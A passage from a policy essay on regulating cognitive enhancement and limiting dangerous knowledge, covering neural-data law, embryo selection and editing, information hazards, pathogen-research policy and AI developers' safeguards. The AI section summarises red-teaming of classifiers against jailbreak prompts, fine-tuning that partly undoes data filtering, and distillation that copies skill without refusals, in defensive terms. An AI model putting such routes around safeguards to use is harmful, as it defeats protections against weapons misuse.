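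Colorado was the first US state to add neural data to its privacy law, in a change that took effect in August 2024. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* counts ten states that have drafted such laws and four that have passed them, each with its own definition. Colorado's law covers biological data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. An employer who used brain signals only to check whether workers were concentrating could argue that the law did not apply. In California, companies, unions and lawmakers are competing to shape the rules on employers' use of brain sensors, according to *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026).

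Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that there is no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to rely on its general power to pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. The MIND Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would have the FTC study how companies use neural data and recommend a regulatory framework. Another federal bill could remove some existing protection. In *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) describe a House Republican bill that would replace state data privacy laws with a single national standard and would not let individuals sue companies.

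The broadest statement on neurotechnology is the Recommendation that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2025. It is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes, but all 194 member states negotiated it. A guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions sets out what it recommends:

- Employers should use neurotechnology only if each worker has agreed in advance and can withdraw at any time.
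- Nobody should use it to optimise the performance of healthy children.
- Laws on enhancement should not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity.

The Recommendation also promotes the peaceful use of neurotechnology. This comes closer to addressing the risk of dangerous science than anything in the privacy laws, but it gives a national regulator little to enforce. A stimulator that greatly improved a weapons researcher's concentration could satisfy every privacy law described here if the researcher consented and the manufacturer protected the data.

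### Choosing embryos

Clinics in the United States may rank embryos by predicted intelligence, while clinics in the United Kingdom may not.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the law | Parents may select for a trait unless a law forbids it | Clinics may test only for purposes that Parliament has listed |
| Ranking by predicted intelligence | Legal, and companies sell it | Unlawful |
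| Who supervises | No federal body decides which traits are acceptable | The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) |
| Penalty | None specific to selecting traits | Loss of the clinic's licence, and possibly criminal charges |

The FDA tried to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use, which would include embryo tests, as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck down that attempt in March 2025. In January 2026, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised clinics to use polygenic screening only in supervised research, because nobody has shown that it predicts accurately or is safe. But the society cannot stop companies from selling the test. Live Science (2026) reports that Nucleus and Herasight are in this market and that Germany and France have banned polygenic selection.

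Parents who pay to have embryos genetically scored may get very little for their money. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* points out that parents choosing an embryo now would wait decades to learn whether predictions about late-onset diseases were correct. It adds that the scores come from studies of people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up in very different conditions.

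British law permits embryo tests for serious inherited conditions when a family is at particular risk. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* why polygenic screening (PGT-P) fails this requirement. He adds that it may reduce a couple's chance of having a baby, because parents may discard healthy embryos over risks that never materialise. The NHS's Genomics Education Programme reports that a clinic offering the test could lose its licence and face prosecution.

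Some couples get round the ban by obtaining an embryo's genetic data from a permitted test and sending it to an American company for scoring, as Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* describes. Thompson says that clinics are not allowed to act on the results, and that patients have no automatic right to the raw data. In Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, a clinic founder disagrees about the data and says that in one such case the laboratory would have broken the law by refusing to hand it over. A court may have to settle this dispute over data law.

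Even if Thompson is right, the HFEA will struggle to enforce its position. British clinics routinely ask patients which embryo they would prefer, and a couple can name one without saying why. Cristina Hickman, who founded a London fertility clinic, doubts that a judge would make a couple accept a different embryo. Hickman would rather legalise the test so that doctors could explain its limits to people who will use it anyway. That is a reasonable argument about patient safety, but legalisation would probably also lead more people to select for intelligence.

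### Editing embryos

Embryo selection only chooses among combinations of genes the parents could have passed on anyway. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the child's descendants may inherit the change. Many countries ban heritable editing, and the bans grew stricter after a Chinese scientist ignored the professional consensus against it.

In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of the first genetically edited babies. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The embryos were healthy, so giving them resistance to a virus could count as preventive medicine, like a vaccine, or as an enhancement. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific offence,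 punishable by up to seven years in prison. The punishment may deter others, but the authorities acted only after the children were born.

British law makes it a crime to place an edited embryo in a woman. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that binds about 30 countries, forbids changing the genome of a person's descendants. It allows other genome changes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, so it prohibits genetic enhancement even when the changes would not be inherited. The United Kingdom and the United States have not joined the convention.

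The United States blocks heritable editing through its annual budget. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would first require applying to the FDA to run a clinical trial. Normally, a trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. But US Congress' *H.R. 5371*, which funded the FDA for the 2026 fiscal year, bars the agency from acknowledging an application that involves heritable changes and treats it as never received. The 30 days never start, so the FDA cannot approve the trial even if its scientists think it would be safe.

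This kind of ban, known as a rider, is strict, but it covers only one fiscal year, so Congress has to keep renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it from a draft budget, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House passed a 2027 budget containing the same rider in June 2026. The annual vote gives lawmakers a regular chance to respond to new evidence, but it has the same weakness as a sunset clause. If Congress failed to renew the rider, the ban would lapse and the FDA would regain the power to consider applications.

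The rider also does not restrict laboratory research. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Cathy Tie describes how her New York company, Origin Genomics, extracts stem cells from donated embryos and tests whether its editing tools can correct mutations that cause disease. She hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the rider. One couple who donated embryos want to spare their children an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer. The rider treats them the same as someone who wants a child with a better memory, though it is much easier to sympathise with the couple.

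Tie says she has no interest in enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, does not think the companies are being honest, and told NPR that their real business is improving babies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley where about 100 people discussed engineering smarter children as well as preventing disease. It also reports that in 2025 three startups hoped to edit embryos: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, which Tie co-founded and which closed in March 2026.

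Preventive has raised $30 million, with backing from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that relays British and American press reports, says the company has considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no current plans to start pregnancies and will publish its safety results even if they are negative.

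Cost will not be much of an obstacle to embryo editing if it works. Undark cites an estimate by Harrington that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapy for a living patient often costs millions. But even if every family using IVF chose enhancement, it would reach few children, because IVF accounted for only 2.6% of American births in 2023. Editing for intelligence is also much harder than correcting one mutation, because a large gain would require changes to many genes, each with a small and uncertain effect.

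### What the rules protect

Regulators applying these rules have almost no reason to consider what an enhanced person might go on to invent.

| Rules | What they mainly protect | Effect on the speed of science |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of drugs for disorders | Patients' safety | Discourage companies from developing drugs for healthy people |
| Laws on controlled drugs | People at risk of abuse and addiction | Limit supply but leave an illegal market |
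| Neural-data laws | Privacy and consent | Almost none |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Consent, fairness and children | Little, since no government has to follow it |
| British limits on embryo testing | Patients and their future children | Keep selection for intelligence out of British clinics, apart from the loophole |
| Bans on heritable editing | Children and their descendants | Postpone the most powerful genetic methods |

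Several of the rules slow enhancement anyway. The approval system gives companies little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug for healthy people, which may be partly why nobody sells one that clearly improves difficult reasoning. This is an unreliable safeguard against acceleration, because it would disappear if a company developed a dementia drug that also worked in healthy people. The drug would pass the ordinary safety review, and doctors could then prescribe it off-label.

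Lawmakers could require a regulator to consider whether a cognitive enhancement would speed up dangerous technology. When the FDA reviews opioids, it already gives some weight to harm to people other than the patient, since a patient's relatives may take the pills. It can study overdoses among relatives, but it has no comparable evidence about whether improving a million people's memory would lead someone to engineer a dangerous virus sooner. It would also have to estimate how many cures those people might find. If the FDA rejected a drug on these grounds, the company would have a good case that the decision was arbitrary.

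Regulating dangerous work is more practical than regulating the people who might do it. Suppose a million people take an effective enhancer and one in 1,000 of them works with dangerous pathogens. A ban would take the drug away from 999,000 people to slow down the other 1,000. Laboratory safety rules would cover all 1,000, as well as their colleagues who don't take the drug. These rules would miss people working in secret, and they would do nothing about a discovery in a harmless field that later turned out to have a military use. But a ban would also miss many people working in secret, because anyone willing to build an illegal weapon would probably be willing to get the drug illegally.

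If a drug greatly improved reasoning, a government might want time to prepare. The US government can impose its existing quotas only on drugs with a potential for abuse, but Congress could authorise a temporary quota that would take effect if trials in healthy people showed an improvement above a set size. Embryo selection gives lawmakers decades to watch how many parents use it and how well it works before they decide whether it affects the pace of science.

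### Proposals for regulating enhancement as such

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that the focus on disease is a mistake. It holds back useful drugs, they say, and encourages doctors to label ordinary variation as illness, since patients need a diagnosis to get a prescription. They also consider it unfair, because well-informed people with good connections can find a doctor who will help them. They want regulators to be able to assess enhancements openly as enhancements, and suggest that public subsidies could help disadvantaged people afford them.

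Greely and colleagues presume that mentally competent adults may use drugs to enhance their thinking. They want research on the risks and benefits, guidance from professional bodies, and policies against coercion and unfairness. For example, a university could keep examinations fair by offering every candidate the same drug for free. Greely defended this general approach in a later essay, arguing for regulating how people use enhancements rather than banning them. The original article drew considerable hostility. Shanks (2008), in *Nature Makes News*, objected that it aimed to help society accept enhancement while admitting that nobody yet knew whether the new drugs were safe and effective.

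Both proposals would address many of the usual objections to enhancement, but they would also speed up dangerous technology more. If 1% of people could afford an effective drug and a subsidy raised this to half the population, access would be much fairer, but there would be 50 times as many enhanced people. A government worried about both unfairness and dangerous science would have to decide which mattered more. At present it has little reason to accept the extra risk, because the drugs it would subsidise do not seem to make people better at difficult problems.

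Other people want prohibition, at least for genetic methods. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, fears that permitting it even for disease could lead to engineered people with selected traits. A moratorium is easy to justify on safety grounds while editing mistakes could be inherited for generations. That argument will weaken if the technique becomes reliable, and people who oppose enhancement for other reasons will then have to argue for those reasons directly.

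National bans also protect a country's residents much better than they slow science worldwide. Suppose a country with a fifth of the world's scientists bans a risky enhancement and prevents 90% of its use there. The ban spares residents 90% of the injuries. But if scientists everywhere would otherwise have used the enhancement at the same rate, the number of enhanced scientists worldwide falls by only 18%. The fall would be smaller if some of the country's scientists moved abroad. R. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism", and people could also travel for embryo selection. The HFEA can discipline a British clinic, but it cannot stop a couple from going to the United States for their whole treatment.

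Governments may not want to stop it either. A government that expected enhanced scientists to strengthen its economy or army could attract clinics with loose rules or pay for the treatment itself, which would give its rivals a reason to do the same. This pressure is weak now, but an effective drug would increase it quickly, since a government could see results within months.

A general ban would also need a workable definition of enhancement. A broad definition could cover iodized salt, which prevents brain damage in children and raises average intelligence where people's diets lack iodine. Few people object to iodized salt, although it has probably enabled more people to become scientists than any smart drug has. A ban could exempt treatments that bring people up to a normal level, but then a ten-point gain in IQ would be legal for someone at 85 and illegal for someone at 115. It could exempt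 education, but then a computer program that trained working memory would be legal while a headset that trained it with mild electrical stimulation might not be. Lawmakers can draw such lines by listing particular drugs and procedures, as they do now, but the list would always be slightly out of date, even though it would be easy to enforce.

The argument from liberty differs by method. An adult can choose to take a drug and later stop, so Greely and colleagues have a strong case for leaving the choice to the individual, provided employers and universities do not require it. An embryo cannot consent to editing, although children do not consent to their schooling or their parents' genes either. Once the child is born, the state has no acceptable way to undo the enhancement. A government that barred enhanced people from studying biology would be punishing them for their parents' decision, and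 most would never have wanted to hurt anyone.

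## Limiting the spread of dangerous knowledge

If it is more practical to regulate dangerous work than the people who might do it, the knowledge that the work produces is an obvious place to start, but it is very hard to control. Inspectors can weigh, count and lock up the plutonium or enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon. A file is free to copy, its owner may never notice that someone has stolen it, and no authority can make people forget what they have read. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) similarly contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody has released their weights (the trained parameters).

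Keeping a discovery secret doesn't stop other people from making it. Suppose one group keeps its solution to a problem secret while five others are still working on it, each with an independent 20% chance of solving it in a given year. The chance that none of them solves it that year is 0.8^5, or 33%. If AI raises each group's chance to 40%, this falls to 0.6^5, or 8%. So secrecy delays the spread of a discovery for less time when science moves faster.

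Defenders often need the same facts as attackers. A laboratory that monitors bird flu cannot look out for dangerous mutations unless it is told which ones they are.

### Information hazards and tacit knowledge

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave the problem its usual name. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility of spreading it, because the information may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms that the information can take:

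- In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the rest. Merely showing that something is possible can help.
- In an attention hazard, the facts are already public, but somebody points out which of them matter. An attacker has countless options, and this shortens the search.

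These forms need different treatment. An editor can delete a sequence from a paper, but cutting details doesn't remove an idea hazard when the paper's title contains the idea. Attention hazards are the most awkward for a regulator because a ban draws attention to what it prohibits. Bostrom's example of a failed ban is *Spycatcher*, a dull book by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to suppress it.

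All of this concerns knowledge that people can write down. Tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words, spreads much more slowly. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published articles alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Tacit knowledge can also disappear. American weapons laboratories struggled for years to resume making a classified material called Fogbank, because they had kept few records and most of the people who knew how to make it had left.

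People disagree about how much hands-on skill AI can replace. Some read the Active Site trial as evidence that the need for such skill still protects society, while others attribute the result to bad advice that newer models can correct. Collins's study of laser laboratories suggests a middle position. Those laboratories lacked an experienced person to ask, and an AI model can do part of that job by answering questions about an experiment that has just failed. It is a poorer substitute for someone at the bench who notices that the student is holding the tube wrongly.

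Editors have sometimes judged a method safe to publish because only a few specialists could carry it out. If AI enables many more people to use it, that judgement will no longer hold, and nobody can take back a paper that is already public.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

Early in 1939 physicists learned that the uranium nucleus could split. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how people reacted, it was common knowledge that a terrible bomb had come closer. Nobody yet knew whether the split released the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, then in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February. As he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the question privately and publish nothing if the neutrons existed.

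Leading American and British physicists agreed that spring to hold back further results. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, Joliot refused, apparently because *Physical Review* had printed a letter sent before all the Americans had joined. Joliot's group had already reported in March that fission released neutrons. About a month later, the German physicist Paul Harteck wrote to his country's war office about the new physics. Joliot's refusal alone defeated the agreement, and physicists kept publishing most results for about another year.

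The second attempt went better. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication. *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976) dates the start of fairly complete self-censorship to more than a year after the first attempt. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted a paper on the element now called plutonium, but it was not published during the war (APS News, 2024). Enrico Fermi also withheld his measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a misleading result from impure graphite, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians dispute how much difference this made, because German officials also considered the cost of purifying graphite.

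Withholding papers also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

After the war, outsiders quickly filled in what Smyth's report had left out. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on how the bomb worked, starting from the report and using their own knowledge to extrapolate. They compiled their notes into a book early in 1946, according to Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012). Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, argued that there was "no secret to be kept". According to CERN Courier, they had warned that many countries and even private groups could make bombs if they obtained fissionable material.

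The secrecy probably gained a few years at most, but at an unusually important time. It depended on a small number of physicists who mostly knew one another, sent their papers to the same few journals and feared the same enemy. Controls on materials have lasted much longer.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked it out from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

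In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979 that stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He did so because he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anybody build one at home. He accepted that the order restricted the press in a way American courts almost never allow.

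The order lasted about six months. By going to court, the government had revealed that a journalist without clearance had got something important right, the kind of attention hazard Bostrom describes. A researcher working for the defence found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about bombs, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

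No higher court ever decided whether the government can restrict an idea that a citizen works out alone. Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, but that is little evidence for or against secrecy, since any country that tried would still have needed fissile material to build the ordinary atomic bomb that sets off the larger one. A court order is a bad way to protect a conclusion that several determined amateurs can reach from public sources. It might work better for a long, exact piece of data that only one laboratory has.

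### Bird flu and the board that changed its mind

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments the following month, but the pause lasted about a year.

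The board had wanted the missing details to go to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, sending them the material and making sure it went no further. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

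The board said it changed its mind because the revised papers explained more clearly what the viruses could do, and Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board had also heard more about how the findings might help countries monitor bird flu. These were sensible reasons, but a decision that depends on the wording of a draft is fragile, and by then many people had already seen the results. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, and had granted one. This power is much stronger than an advisory board's, but it applied only because the paper had to cross a border.

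Fourteen years later, surveillance laboratories check samples for mutations of the kind these experiments identified, and there is no public evidence that anybody has misused the papers. But if the probability of misuse in any one year was small, one would expect to see no misuse so far even if publication was unwise. The clearest lesson is that a funder can refuse such work before it begins, while an editor receives the paper only after the work is done and the virus exists.

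### American policy on dangerous pathogen research

The US government has mostly acted through funding since then. It adopted a policy on dual-use research in March 2012, stopped paying for some experiments in 2014, and replaced that pause with case-by-case review in 2017. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

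The replacement has appeared, but almost 11 months late. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It identifies seven outcomes that can make research dangerous, such as making an agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment, and it applies them as follows:

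| Research | Status under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Federally funded, seeks or substantially risks one of the seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
| Federally funded, and could potentially lead to one of those outcomes with serious harm | Allowed if an independent board finds that it stays outside the prohibited category |
| Federally funded work abroad involving countries, institutions or people "of concern" | Prohibited |
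| Purely computational, including the design of new agents | Not prohibited, unless it involves an entity of concern |
| Funded without federal money | Not prohibited, but institutions that also take federal money must report it each year |

Scientists have to state in writing whether their work falls into a risky category, and the board may check up to a quarter of the denials each year. An institution can lose its funding for up to five years over a breach. This is a strong threat to a university, but it has no force against a company or a rich individual who doesn't want federal money. According to the policy, Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research.

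Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and says it would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also likes its move away from lists of named pathogens, since no list can anticipate everything researchers will do. But the American Society for Microbiology thinks the broad categories could impede work on infectious disease and future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse people. They have reason to worry, because the definition of a biological agent covers microbes that harm any living organism, which would include a virus that infects only bacteria. The policy's reach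 therefore depends almost entirely on whether a reviewer foresees "significant negative societal consequences".

One of those possible consequences is an information hazard, so a reviewer can object to an experiment because of what readers would learn from it, even if the laboratory is safe. The policy is much less strict about publication, only suggesting that journals consider extra review.

The exemption for computation is the rule's weakest part for managing AI risk. The rule requires review of a grant to make a dangerous virus designed by an AI system, but not of a grant to produce only the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor AI in biology without banning its use in hazardous projects. A ban on computational work would hurt vaccine designers, and a design harms nobody until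 someone makes it. Even so, the rule is stricter about laboratory work than about design files, although files can spread more easily.

The policy is not yet fully working. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the board. The policy gives two deadlines for their guidance to universities, 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which fall in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. A summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) on 17 November mentions neither the board nor the guidance, and agencies do not appear to have announced either by the start of December. Until they do, projects that the National Institutes of Health flagged in June 2025 remain suspended, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). Laboratories with harmless projects among them have now waited about a year and a half.

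### What an AI company can withhold

The advisory board's plan of December 2011 failed partly because nobody had a way to give the sensitive details only to the right people. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can do this, because it can decide for each account whether the model provides such details.

Most companies start by training the model to refuse certain requests. Many also add classifiers, separate programs that read the question and the answer and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model on 10,000 prompts written to defeat its safeguards. Adding classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

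That is a reduction of about 95%, measured on prompts the company generated itself. Real attackers may be more inventive, or may make less effort. The company's classifiers also don't cover other companies' models.

The 0.38 points are also spread unevenly across users. A virologist may trigger a biology classifier every day, while someone who asks for recipes never will. Vetted access is meant to fix this. Anthropic can exempt approved biology customers from some of its filters. In February 2026, OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who prove their identity use its models for security work that the company otherwise restricts. Vetted access matters even more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a defender looking for a weakness in a program asks much the same questions as an attacker.

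Vetting is better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped write the 2010 guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA, says in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the guidance was stronger on what customers ordered than on why they ordered it. An employer's letter doesn't prove good intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, and he would have passed almost any check. Vetting by employer also shuts out capable independent researchers and those at poor universities the company has never heard of. Vetting still makes monitoring much easier, because there are a few thousand known users to watch rather than everyone with an internet connection.

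### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals, classifiers and vetting all depend on the company keeping control of the model. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The largest public experiment on this is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first filtered the data, using a list of keywords to find documents that might concern biological threats and a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

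The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the unfiltered one and did as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply once a model has been trained. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard on an open-weight model can last for a while after release.

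Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month. It used a classifier to remove material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its models' training data. On a test of harmful knowledge, this reduced the models' advantage over random guessing by a third, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks.

Biological models, which learn from genetic sequences rather than text, are a harder case. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that other people could partly undo this protection by modifying the model. The ability they recovered was weak, with the modified model scoring 0.6 on one test where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

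All these models are small compared with the frontier. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, or reason well enough not to need them. Filtering limits what a model knows and leaves its reasoning alone, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend it alongside other safeguards. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) also favours a layered strategy. The layers differ in what they need from the developer:

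| Safeguard | Works while the developer runs the model | Works after the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Mostly | Little |
| Classifiers | Mostly | No |
| Vetted access | Yes, if the checks are good | No |
| Filtered training data | Partly | Partly |

Filtering the training data also withholds knowledge from people with legitimate uses for it, which the test scores do not measure. A doctor in a remote hospital asking about a rare infection would be using the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. Developers could keep an unfiltered version for vetted users, but training a large model twice is expensive.

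### Copying a model through its answers

Others can also copy knowledge that a developer never published. In distillation, somebody puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies do this openly with their own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that a medium-sized model trained on its R1 model's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it to solve problems by trial and error. Distillation also cost less than the trial-and-error training.

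Distillation works without the consent of the stronger model's owner. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but nobody in the field doubts that distillation works. The copy may gain the original's skill without its refusals, and the copy's owner may release the weights.

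When someone copies a model by training another on its answers, classifiers give some protection, because a model that never answers dangerous questions provides no dangerous answers to train on. The copy still learns general skill at reasoning or programming, which is a large part of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

### How long closed models stay ahead

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In late 2024, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

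A restriction that covers only closed models therefore keeps an ability from the public for about four months, or up to seven for cyberattacks. If the government takes three months after a model's release to impose the restriction, the four months shrink to about one. METR's time horizon doubles every four months, so open models that lag by four months can handle tasks half as long as the best closed models can, or a little under a third as long if they lag by seven.

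Four months can be enough to repair a serious flaw in widely used software, provided that defenders get the model first. It is rarely enough to defend against a biological threat. The first authorised vaccine against Covid-19 took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The international goal for the next pandemic is 100 days, which nobody has yet met and which would still use up most of the four months. Improving ventilation in buildings takes years. A permanent rule would at least give defenders a few months with each new ability before the public gets it.

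The lag is an average over many abilities, so it could be shorter or longer for a particular danger. It would be longer if an open-weight developer filtered its data well, or if a company kept its best model entirely private, because rivals could not train on the model's answers. A speed limit that bound only American companies could shorten it. If they halved their pace and open-weight developers kept theirs, a four-month lead would be gone in eight months, although developers who learn from American models would presumably slow down too.

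In his paper on information hazards, Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster when the leader is further ahead, and that it may be impossible to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If AI works like this, a company that races ahead also speeds up everyone else, and the only way to keep an ability from the public for longer is to develop it later.

### The case for openness

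Open-weight models have advantages that regulators should consider. Researchers can examine them in ways that a company would never allow with its own product. O'Brien and colleagues could test their filters only because they controlled both the data and the weights, and other people can now check the work. Open models also keep prices down by giving customers an alternative to a few large companies, and restrictions would strengthen the companies that already lead. A hospital can also run an open model without sending its patients' records elsewhere.

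Openness also helps people find mistakes. Physics Today (1976) reports that British scientists before the war abhorred secrecy and thought that interfering with open criticism would pervert science as well as slow it. The graphite episode supports their view, since Bothe's mistake went uncorrected because the physicists who knew better kept quiet. That silence helped the Allies, but secrecy in a vaccine programme could leave the programme's own mistakes uncorrected.

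The case for open models as a aid to defence is mixed. Thousands of programmers, including those in countries where an American company offers no service, can use an open model to repair their own software. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and an attacker needs only one person who hasn't. Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology, because a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected, and letting everyone download the same model doesn't speed up any of those steps.

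American law protects much of this openness. Courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance, which is why the *Progressive* injunction was unusual. In a 1990s case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code can be protected speech, but it later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. No court has settled whether a model's weights count as speech. A government could argue that weights are more like a machine than an article, because nobody reads them and they do a job when a computer runs them. A narrow rule on models that fail a specific biological test would have a better chance in court than a general requirement to get a licence before publishing.

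In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. That was reasonable at the time. The models have since become much more capable and the lag is still short, so the argument now depends more on which knowledge is involved. Most research and nearly all competition could continue if developers left a small body of virology out of their open models. A rule against releasing capable models at all would prevent far more of both, and developers in other countries would still release theirs.

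## Controlling synthetic DNA and advanced chips

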